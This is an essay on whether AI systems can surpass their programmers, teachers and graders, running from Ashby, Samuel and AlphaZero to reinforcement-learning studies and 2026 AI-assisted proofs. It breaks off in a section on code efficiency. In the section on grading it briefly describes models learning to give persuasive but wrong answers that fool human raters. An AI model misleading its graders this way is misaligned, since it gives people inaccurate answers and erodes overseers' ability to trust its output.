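Most of the fourfold yearly growth in training compute has come from higher spending, which can't keep growing this fast. If spending grew 2.5-fold a year for another decade, it would rise about 9,500-fold, turning $10 billion into $95 trillion, close to the world's yearly economic output. *METR Time Horizons* puts the limit a few years away, because sustaining the growth past 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

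The supply of chips and electricity has to grow as well. If chips become 1.5 times as energy-efficient each year (an assumption for illustration), quadrupling compute every year requires about 2.7 times as much power each year. After four years, a 100-megawatt data centre would need a successor of about 5,000 megawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Companies can build more power plants and chip factories, but these take years to complete.

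Progress may not reach these limits soon. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, though METR has little confidence in that conclusion. Genewein and colleagues think the current pace might continue until at least the end of the decade, but they also think current methods might reach their limits by then.

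Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model how slower growth in compute would affect the time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, the horizon is therefore a power of effective compute and its growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute growth halves, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

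To check the power law, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, where the training method stays the same. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose with compute in nearly straight lines, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation. Correcting for inefficient training raised that to about 95%. They don't consider the evidence decisive, because it covers only two families and the lines flattened somewhat among the largest models.

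They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The horizon at 50% success reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the horizon at 80% reaches it seven years later than the simple trend suggests. These dates start from the seven-month trend and are now too late, but the proportional rule can still be applied to newer figures. If spending stopped growing, better hardware would still raise compute 1.5-fold a year. Under the rule, a doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to about a year, and one of seven months to about two years. Growth would remain exponential unless compute stopped growing completely, and even then horizons would keep rising, though more and more slowly, as research continued on the existing machines.

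The weak point is the assumption that compute alone drives research. It excludes the possibility that AI systems improve algorithms fast enough to make up for scarce compute, and people who expect faster-than-exponential growth rely on that possibility. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster compute growth, the strict proportional rule has already failed in that case.

A real slowdown in compute growth would therefore distinguish between these views better than another curve fitted to past results. Whitfill and colleagues expect the doubling time to lengthen in proportion to the slowdown. In Ge and colleagues' two-part model, progress levels off without a new breakthrough, even if compute keeps growing. If AI systems can take over the research, horizons should keep doubling just as fast, or faster, even as compute growth slows.

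## Whether a program can exceed what its author knows

All of these forecasts depend on compute, data and new methods, and none has a term for how good the programmers are. If the author-limit claim is true, that is a serious omission, because every one of the curves should flatten at about the level of the people who write the code. The argument for the claim is short:

1. A program does only what its author specified.
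2. An author can specify only what he or she knows.
3. Therefore a program can't outperform its author.

The first premise was common sense in the early decades of computing. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) told Fortune readers that somebody has to give a computer minutely detailed rules for not only what to do but how to do it. The idea still has defenders. Halpern argues in The American Scholar that a computer is useful precisely because it can't think, since it preserves people's thoughts in a form that a machine can execute.

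### Lovelace and Turing

Ada Lovelace made her remark in the notes to her translation of an article about Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he designed but never built. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". But in the same notes she suggested that it might compose elaborate music if somebody could express the relations between musical sounds in a form it could handle. Her remark was about where the ideas come from, and she set no limit on how good the results could be.

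The mathematician Alan Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that if her objection means a machine can never surprise us, it is false, because machines often surprised him. This isn't his best reply, because a buggy program also surprises its author without doing anything better than the author could.

His better reply is that the objection wrongly assumes that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. Someone can write a program that finds the millionth decimal digit of pi without knowing that digit. The author has specified the answer, in the sense that a correct program can't produce any other, but knows only the procedure, which directly contradicts the second premise.

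Turing also proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then teaching it. He expected the teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside the machine. Such a machine's behavior depends on its lessons as well as its code, which puts the first premise in doubt too.

### Ashby's chess player

Chess gave people a way to test the argument. It is a finite game, so its rules alone determine the best move in every position. But an average game lasts 84 single moves, with about 38 legal options for each (Ensmenger, 2011, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*). That makes around 10¹³³ possible sequences, far too many for any computer to examine, so a person can know the rules perfectly and still play badly.

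Claude Shannon, who published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, wrote that under some circumstances the machine "might well defeat the program designer" (Shannon, 1950). He thought its chief weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes. Scientific American has republished the magazine piece in which he wrote this as *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning*.

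In *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* (1952), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked whether a machine could outplay its designer through better judgement, using strategies the designer had never thought of, rather than by examining more moves than the designer has time for. He concluded that it could, if it varied its play at random and kept the variations that won. The designer would need to know how to tell who had won, but not which strategies were good.

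In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956), Ashby addressed the argument that a program cannot exceed its author. He compared it to a medieval engineer's belief that no machine could multiply a man's power, because a man gets no more work out of a lever than he puts in. But a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace drives a whole factory without breaking any law of physics, because his small effort releases the much larger energy of the coal.

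Ashby thought that selection could be amplified in the same way, and measured it in bits. Suppose a man who needs a plumber knows two, Brown and Green, and picks Green, which is one bit of selection. His secretary then does nearly all the selecting, log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, by finding Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory.

He had also built the Homeostat, a machine that worked on this principle. It consisted of four connected boxes, each with a needle that was supposed to stay in the middle. When the needles strayed, the machine tried new internal settings until they were stable again. Ashby had taken about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers, and he didn't know in advance which ones would work.

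Searching for the right settings can take too long. If a machine has a thousand settings with a hundred possible values each, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and no computer could try more than a tiny fraction of them. But if each setting can be chosen separately, 100,000 trials are enough, which would take a little over a day at one per second. Ashby also pointed out that search is much easier when small changes in the settings cause small changes in the result. Karpathy's names program relies on this to adjust its weights without trying combinations at random.

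Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked on John von Neumann's computer at Princeton, objected to Ashby's chess player on the grounds that randomness adds no information. He was right that a random string contains no information about chess, but in Ashby's design the information comes from the results of the games. Roger Conant, who later edited Ashby's papers, makes this point in his introduction by counting the environment as part of the machine's true designer.

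Bigelow's objection is stronger against a machine that only plays itself, because all its results follow from the rules, the code and the random numbers, with nothing added from outside. But the designer already has enough information to play perfectly, since the rules determine the best moves. People lack the time to work those moves out, which brings us back to Turing's reply.

### Samuel's checkers program

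Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, tested this question with a program that played checkers (draughts). In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program after only 8 or 10 hours of play.

The program looks at least three single moves ahead, and further if captures are pending. It scores each position it reaches with a weighted sum,

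score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Each x measures a feature of the position, such as the number of squares a side can move to, and each weight w sets how much that feature counts. The program then works backwards from the scores, assuming the opponent always chooses the reply worst for it. This procedure, called minimax, gives the move with the best guaranteed score.

Samuel supplied the rules, the list of possible features and the basic aim of having more pieces than the opponent. In the learning experiments, he let the program set the other weights, including whether a feature was good or bad. He also chose not to add standard openings or other human knowledge of how to play.

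The program learned in two ways. It compared the score it gave a position before looking ahead with the score it obtained after looking ahead, then adjusted the weights to bring the two closer together. It also memorised positions along with their scores. If a stored score came from looking three moves ahead, and the program reached that position at the end of another three-move search, the score was as good as one from a six-move search, and using it took almost no extra time.

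Beating Samuel was not much of an achievement in itself. His follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), describes the programmer as "not a very good checker player". The program did worse against better players. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played against it by mail, but drew a hurried game in person. The Pacific Coast champion also beat it twice.

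The program was, in a sense, limited by its author. It improved quickly while adjusting its weights but soon reached a plateau, which Samuel blamed on the list of features. People had written that list, which had 27 items at the time. Some of the world's best players had advised Samuel, but they couldn't explain what they knew in terms he could use. The program could find better weights than Samuel could, but it had no way to add a feature that everybody had left out. Even so, it reached a plateau above Samuel's own level of play.

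Samuel's skill as a programmer mattered far more than his skill at checkers. For example, he used alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that can't affect the final choice because one of the players would have avoided them earlier. According to Samuel, this cuts a ten-move search from over 1,000 hours to about five minutes if the program happens to examine the moves in the ideal order. In practice the saving was smaller, though still often a thousandfold. A poor checkers player can therefore write a better checkers program than a champion if he is a much better programmer.

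### Wiener's thesis and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, drew on the checkers result in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) to argue that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". Checkers programs that learned could beat the people who had programmed them. Opponents reported originality in the tactics, and even in how the programs weighted different parts of their strategy.

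Wiener thought a machine could surpass its designer without being more intelligent. It might just be so fast that people understand how it did a task only long after it has finished. The designer could in principle explain every step and still lose every game. Wiener also expected the brain to remain better than machines at some level of thought for a long time, though he thought that level would keep rising.

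Samuel disagreed four months later in the same journal, Science. *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, from Today in Science History, excerpts his reply. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

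Samuel's statement is surprising, because his own program had beaten him. He was probably talking about goals, while Wiener was talking about performance as well. Samuel's program illustrates both. He set its goal by making extra pieces count in its favour, and the program found a better way to reach that goal than he knew. Samuel noted that with the sign reversed, it would have played "give-away" checkers, where losing pieces is good, and learning would have made it better and better at that.

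If Samuel's sentence is about skill, his own results contradict it. But he never accepted Wiener's wider worries, and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981) he called them an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation. He also noted that in 1952 Wiener had expected computers to stay severely limited because their parts took up much more space than the brain's. Chips with a million circuit elements were on the way by the time Samuel wrote.

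### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

Two later programs, Deep Blue and AlphaZero, beat far stronger opponents in nearly opposite ways. Deep Blue was IBM's chess computer. AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its chess opponent was Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional chess programs.

| | What people wrote | What the machine worked out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
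| Samuel's program | Rules, search, list of features | Weights of the features | Beat its author, lost to champions |
| Deep Blue | Rules, search, about 8,000 features and most of their weights | Where each move leads | Beat world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997 |
| AlphaZero | Rules, search, learning procedure | Features and weights | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish |

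None of the people who wrote Deep Blue could have hoped to win a match against Kasparov. The team had help from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, and one of its members, Murray Campbell, had been close to master strength. Masters start at a rating of about 2,200, and Kasparov's was around 2,800. By the Elo formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent should score about 3% of the points against them.

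They won with a machine that examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. Their win refutes the simple author-limit argument, but Ashby had set aside this kind of victory. Deep Blue's method of evaluating a single position came mostly from its programmers and advisers and was cruder than a grandmaster's judgement, but the machine could apply it to billions of positions within a few minutes.

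AlphaZero comes much closer to what Ashby had in mind. Its code contained the rules of chess but no openings, piece values or human games. Its neural network, which estimates who is winning and which moves look promising, started with random weights. The program played against itself, using a tree search to choose better moves than the network would have suggested alone. Training then adjusted the weights so that the network predicted the eventual winner and the moves the search had chosen. The improved network made the next searches better, and the cycle repeated.

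AlphaZero was playing better than Stockfish after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. The full training run took nine hours and 44 million games. AlphaZero won their match while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, so its judgement must have been better. The margin was only about 50 Elo points, because most of the games were draws.

One of AlphaZero's authors, DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, was a very good chess player who reached a rating of about 2,300 at 13. But that is hundreds of points below Kasparov, and Stockfish was already far beyond any human, so AlphaZero's strength can't have come from what Hassabis or his colleagues knew about chess. Its network also formed its own features, so it didn't rely on a human-made list like the one that had held back Samuel's program.

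People still contributed a lot to AlphaZero. Gary Marcus pointed out in 2018 that its tree search was built in, so it did not learn everything from scratch. This fairly corrects the popular story, but the search contains no knowledge of how to play chess well. The DeepMind team used the same general method for all three games.

The AlphaZero example is limited mainly because chess has exact rules and a definite winner, so the program could play millions of games and score each one with certainty. No exact rules exist for scoring a business plan or legal advice, and systems for that kind of work learn largely from human examples.

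### Chollet's version of the argument

Someone can accept all of this and still doubt that people could build a machine with greater general intelligence than their own. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that billions of human brains have existed and none has designed an intelligence greater than itself. He concludes that a single brain can't do it, and he expects future AI systems to be no more capable than we are of designing something more intelligent than themselves.

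AlphaZero's success at board games doesn't refute this, since it can't do anything else. But the historical record is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the billions of people who have lived, very few have tried to build an intelligent machine. They started in the mid-twentieth century, and for decades they had less computing power than a modern phone. The same reasoning in 1900 would have led to the false conclusion that nobody would ever fly a powered aeroplane.

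Chollet's argument is also about individuals, but no single person writes a frontier AI system. Teams with tools can build things that none of their members could build alone, such as a modern airliner. Chollet himself thinks that most human ability resides in culture and tools, and he expects civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI. So even on his view, the competence of individual engineers doesn't cap what they build together.

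Someone who argues that programs are limited by their programmers' skill could instead set the limit at the ability of a whole organisation, or of civilisation. That makes the claim much harder to test, because nobody can say how capable an organisation is with all its tools, and the limit rises whenever the tools improve. The revised claim would also no longer justify the prediction that machines level off near the ability of good engineers.

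Evolution is a counterexample to the principle that a designer must be at least as intelligent as the thing designed. Natural selection has no intelligence, yet it produced human beings. Ashby noted how closely his own method of selection resembled natural selection. But evolution took billions of years, so it doesn't show that people can do the same in any useful time. Chollet is still right that nobody has built a machine that is better than people at everything.

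### Where the argument still holds

The second premise fails first, because authors can specify something they don't know by describing how to find or recognise it, as in "the move with the best guaranteed score" or "the weights that win most often". Any program that searches works this way, including Deep Blue, which used little learning.

The first premise is harder to assess because "specified" can mean two things. If it means that the author decided each thing the program does, the premise is false for learning programs such as Samuel's, since he chose neither the weights nor the moves. If it means that everything the program does follows from its code and inputs, the premise is true, but we can't infer from it how well the program performs compared with its author.

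The argument works best for programs whose rules only record what somebody already knows. Ensmenger recounts that in 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine that could play the chess endgame of king and rook against king by itself. The machine followed his method for that endgame and could not find a better method or play any other endgame.

Expert systems, popular in the 1970s and 1980s, applied the same approach to professional work. Programmers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as hundreds of if-then rules. Stanford researchers developed one of the best known, MYCIN, to recommend antibiotics. Like all hand-written rules, MYCIN's covered only what somebody had thought to include.

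Yet even MYCIN could outperform experts. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979), Victor Yu and colleagues asked eight outside specialists to judge treatments for ten patients with meningitis, without telling them which ones came from the program. The judges rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members. Ten patients are too few to establish that MYCIN was better than the best of the five. But a program that contains only human knowledge can combine rules from several people and apply all of them every time, while a tired doctor may forget one. Such a program is therefore limited to the best its experts could do together if they made no mistakes, which may be well above what any of them usually manages.

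## Whether a learning system can exceed its teachers and graders

MYCIN could be no better than its experts' combined rules. Many people suspect that language models have a similar limit, although nobody writes their rules by hand. They think a model that learns from human examples can at best match its teachers, the people who produced those examples, and a model that people reward for good answers can at best satisfy the judgement of those graders. A system can have teachers without graders, or the reverse. AlphaZero had no human teachers but had a perfect grader, since the rules of chess determine who has won. A language model that has only been pretrained has millions of teachers, but nobody has graded its answers. A commercial chatbot has both teachers and graders, so a limit on either could hold it back.

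### Learning from weaker players

In pretraining, a model does best when the probability it gives each continuation matches how often people would write it. A model that perfectly imitates chess players should therefore blunder as often as they do.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that this is correct for exact imitation. Suppose k players contribute equally to the training games, and player i chooses move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y|x). A model that learns perfectly ends up with their average,

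f̄(y|x) = (1/k) × (f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)).

Its expected result over any set of positions is then the average of the players' expected results, which can't be higher than the best player's.

The way around this is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how a trained model turns probabilities into a choice. At temperature 1, the model plays each move in proportion to its probability. Close to zero, it almost always plays the most probable move, as if the players had voted on what to play.

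In one invented position, the players' errors are independent and scatter over many moves. In a second, most players fall for the same trap.

| | Players who choose the best move | Players who choose the most popular bad move | Model finds the best move, temperature 1 | Model finds the best move, temperature near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 40% | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| Shared error | 25% | 55% | 25% | 0% |

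If nine in ten positions are of the first kind, the vote raises the share of best moves from 38.5% to 90%. But it makes the model worse in the trap positions, and a billion more games by the same players wouldn't help.

To test this on real games, Zhang and colleagues trained language models with 50 million weights on games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a chosen rating. The models saw the games as text, without a board or the rules, and forfeited if they failed to produce a legal move in five tries. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish.

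The model trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating of about 1,500 at a temperature near zero. By the Elo formula, that 500-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 95% against the best of its teachers. The model with a limit of 1,300 also reached about 1,500, but the one with a limit of 1,500 did not surpass its teachers, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its training games. They also found that lowering the temperature helped mostly by greatly improving the choice of move in a small share of positions.

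This is a modest exception to the limit. Imitation and voting removed the mistakes that the players didn't share, but the resulting system played at the level of a decent club player, far below a master.

Voting also helps if the teachers have different specialities. Suppose one player understands endgames, another understands openings, and each plays randomly elsewhere. The random moves scatter, so the competent player's moves win the vote in each phase. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this "skill selection" and the removal of errors "skill denoising". They add a third possibility, "skill generalization", in which a model combines what its teachers know to do something none of them could. For example, one teacher may know which town a composer was born in, and another may know which river runs through that town. A model that combines the two facts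 can name the river the composer was born beside, though neither teacher can.

One study used simulated experts who each know part of a network of linked facts, and found that several kinds of diversity in the training data help a model surpass its sources. Large language models are trained on very diverse text, so they have plenty of room to outdo any individual writer. But this diversity doesn't protect them against an error that nearly all the writers make.

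### Whether processing can add information

There is also an argument from information theory that seems to cover every method of training. Let W be some fact about the world, D the training data and M a model made from D alone. Claude Shannon's theory implies that

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D),

where I measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. Processing the data can preserve what it reveals about the world or lose some of it, but can't add to it. So a model apparently can't know more than its teachers have already written down.

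The inequality is a theorem, but like Bigelow's objection to Ashby's chess player, it leaves out the time needed to use the information. By the usual measures, AlphaZero's weights contain little information about chess that isn't in the rules and the training code. They are still very useful to anyone who doesn't have time to work out perfect play from the rules.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) redefines information for observers with limited compute. Roughly, the idea is to find the shortest complete description of a dataset, made up of a model that must run within a time limit and a record of everything the model fails to predict. The length of the model is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure such an observer can learn. What looks random to that observer is measured by the length of the record, called the time-bounded entropy.

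A pseudorandom number generator is a short program whose output looks random. A long stretch of this output has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because an observer who can't reconstruct the program in the time available finds nothing to learn. The games AlphaZero plays against itself also come from a fairly short program, but they are full of patterns that help in other games. Computation can therefore create useful information for an observer with limited computing power, though not for one with unlimited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* also reports that estimates of epiplexity track how well models later perform, which is some evidence that it measures something useful.

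The information argument still applies to facts that somebody has to observe. For example, an AI system can't work out from old data how many fish live in a lake that nobody has surveyed. But that limit depends on what the teachers have observed, not on how clever they are, and a system with access to instruments could make new observations. The argument sets no useful limit in mathematics, where everything to be proved already follows from the axioms.

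### Grading by people and by software

After pretraining, companies improve their models by scoring answers and rewarding the better ones. If people give the scores, the model learns what those people approve of. The model can still exceed their abilities, because people can recognise a better answer than they could write themselves. But raters who can't tell a correct answer from a persuasive wrong one will sometimes reward the wrong one, which teaches the model to be persuasive even when it is wrong.

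On verifiable tasks, software can replace the rater by running tests on a program, comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or checking a formal proof. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions, say eight, to the same problem. Each correct solution scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0. If two of the eight are correct, the average score is 0.25, so the correct solutions are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones are 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens in the correct solutions more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these differences.

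The person who wrote the checker doesn't need to know how to solve the problem, just as the designer of Ashby's chess player only needed to know how to tell who had won. But if all eight solutions fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This form of training can therefore strengthen only what the model already does occasionally.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates ability

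Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only brings out those already present in the base model (the model after pretraining). Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

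Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes a model much better at one but causes it to give up on a rare approach that sometimes solved the other:

| | Success on A | Success on B | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | almost 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many. The base models also assigned reasonable probabilities to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods make a model more reliable at what the base model can already do, and can even narrow the range of what it can do.

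Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training one of Alibaba's Qwen models with random scores raised its result on a maths benchmark by around 20 points, while correct scores raised it by nearly 30. Random scores carry no information about which answers are right, so the training must have brought out something the model already had. Other families of models gained little or nothing from random scores, so the result may reflect the particular features of Qwen more than reinforcement learning in general.

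Other researchers objected to pass@k because a model can get the right answer by guessing. Answers to the AIME, a maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues had read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning for most of those problems. But when Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted only answers with correct reasoning, as judged by another language model, a trained model beat its base model on AIME problems at every number of attempts.

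*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company Nvidia, suggests that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. The researchers trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 varied problems. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and small or absent where it was already good.

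An experiment with invented functions gives clearer evidence, because pretraining can't have covered them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model how each of a set of functions with meaningless names changes a string of letters. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply two functions in a row. Afterwards it could also handle longer chains than any it had trained on. Conventional training on worked examples of the same problems did not produce this ability. The model had learned a general method of combining functions, which counts as a new skill even though it had already been taught each function.

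Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) largely reconcile the two sides. They trained small models from scratch on artificial problems, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. Reinforcement learning extended the range of problems a model could solve in 128 attempts only if the model trained on problems slightly too hard for the base model. Training on easy problems only made the model more reliable, and training on very hard ones helped little, as one would expect when every attempt fails.

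Part of the disagreement is over what counts as having an ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts any base model would eventually write any proof. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the base model finds each with probability 1/16, so it finds all ten about once in a trillion attempts. If training can reward the steps separately, or start with shorter problems, the model might learn to succeed half the time. Someone could still say the base model already had the ability, although its success rate was too low for anyone to use it.

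### The mathematics of 2026

These experiments used models much smaller than the commercial ones. The mathematical results of 2026 can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of pretraining, but they show how far a large system can exceed the people who built and taught it.

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the run began in May, when an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page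 proof was correct but had learned very little from it because it was so hard to read.

It's uncertain how much of that proof the model found on its own. Human mathematicians were already close to a solution. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic working on a rival proof suspected the model of drawing on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies that it did. If he is right, the model learned part of its best-known result from a person.

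That suspicion can hardly explain the hundreds of results OpenAI released in more than 700 papers on 6 October. The most admired was a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said a person who had done this would win an instant Fields Medal. According to an AI-generated summary published with her article, some of the papers later had to be corrected or withdrawn, so the total overstates the number of sound results.

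On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. Thirty-five days before the announcement, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had guessed that a proof would come in 2050, according to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

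Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a mathematical argument. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it the next day and reported that all the steps were valid. Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs.

Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but someone has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. No outsider had yet reported doing so, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*. Checking the statement should take much less work than reading the proof, because the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was 98 or 99% confident in the proof. Anthropic has since used Claude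 to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, thezvi reports, which should help people who want to understand it.

So the proof is very probably correct. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result that day, in which a calm fluid reaches infinite speed without any outside force. That result is less certain for now because its proof depends on a numerical certificate that they hadn't yet released.

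Alpöge contributed a lot to the Riemann proof by choosing the approach and steering the work towards a simpler problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Although Alpöge is a specialist, he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" on those steps. He admits that he isn't yet an expert in those parts of the argument and that his summary of them may make no sense.

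This is much stronger evidence than AlphaZero's chess against the claim that AI is limited by its programmers' skill. Claude is a general language model with human teachers, and none of them could have shown it a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because no finished proof existed. (Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a separate proof of some 900 pages without AI, but it's still a draft.) Lean's developers only needed to write a program that recognises a valid step, and didn't need to know how to prove the hypothesis.

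### Work that software can't check

Mathematics may be a special case because its answers can be checked so reliably. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including improving AI itself. According to Understanding AI, it is equally possible that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

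METR's update of November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, provides some evidence on the second possibility. Besides the longer software tasks, it includes work that requires judgement and is relevant to AI research. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

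The models are also getting better at designing tests. METR rated the best designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", but rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. Either way, models that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis are only just adequate at designing a test, which METR's staff do routinely.

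These results support the view that training works best where software can grade the answers. The models are still below the graders' level, so the results aren't evidence of a cap there. If models caught up with METR's researchers and then stopped improving, that would suggest a cap, but one year of progress is too little to predict whether that will happen. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

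Poor grading may even make a model perform worse than it could by imitating its training examples. In an informal test that thezvi quotes, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave models the lead-up to a scene in an obscure detective novel. She found that they write better when asked to predict what comes next than when asked to write. The first request calls for imitating a human author, while the second brings out a mannered style that she blames for the bad prose. If that style comes from later training, which her test can't establish, the grading in that training is making the models write worse than the human authors they learned from.

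Judgement tasks also have a measurement problem that Lean avoids. METR's researchers decide whether a test design is useful, so a design too original for them to appreciate would get a low score. This probably doesn't explain the present failures, since people usually notice when a test is bad. The problem will matter more as models improve, because the scores of a model that had surpassed its graders could suggest that it had stopped at their level.

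## What good and bad code do to a learning system

Teachers and graders shape what a model learns, but engineers write the code that feeds it the lessons and applies the scores. Programmers usually judge code by whether it does what its author intended (correctness), how little computing time it needs (speed), and how easily other people can understand and change it (maintainability). These qualities can conflict, because tricks that speed up a program often make it harder to read, which makes bugs harder to find.

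Bad code can harm a trained model in three ways:

| Effect | What happens | What cures it |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted compute | The model is worse than the same hardware could have made it | Faster code or more hardware |
| Silent damage | Training runs without any error message, but the model learns less or learns something wrong | Finding the bug |
| True ceiling | The model can't pass a certain level, however much compute and data it gets | Changing the code or the goal it pursues |

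Silent damage is peculiar to learning systems. Suppose a bug made Karpathy's names program skip every name that starts with K. The program would still run, and its loss would still fall, because the loss would be measured only on the remaining names. Somebody would suspect a bug only if they noticed that the output lacked names like Karen.

Code that is hard to maintain harms a learning system indirectly, by slowing down the people who look for bugs and try out new ideas. To support the claim that AI is limited by its programmers' skill, bad code would have to put a ceiling on what AI can do, not just slow its progress.

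### How much speed there is to gain

In 2020, Charles Leiserson and colleagues at MIT timed several programs for multiplying two large square matrices, the kind of arithmetic that dominates AI training. A simple Python program took about seven hours, and the same method in C took nine minutes. They then used all the machine's processor cores, kept the data in fast memory near the cores, and used special instructions that do several multiplications at once. The final version took 0.41 seconds, over 60,000 times faster than the Python program, and still reached only about 40% of the machine's theoretical peak speed.

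The comparison somewhat overstates how much good programming helps. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), which describes a similar test, points out that Python is completely unsuited to this problem, so the results are exaggerated. AI companies also made most of these gains long ago. Their researchers write in Python, but their code runs the heavy arithmetic through routines that specialists have tuned for each chip.

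The remaining waste shows up in a figure called model FLOPs utilization, the share of the hardware's peak speed that a training run uses for necessary arithmetic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

utilization = (tokens per second × operations per token) / peak operations per second.

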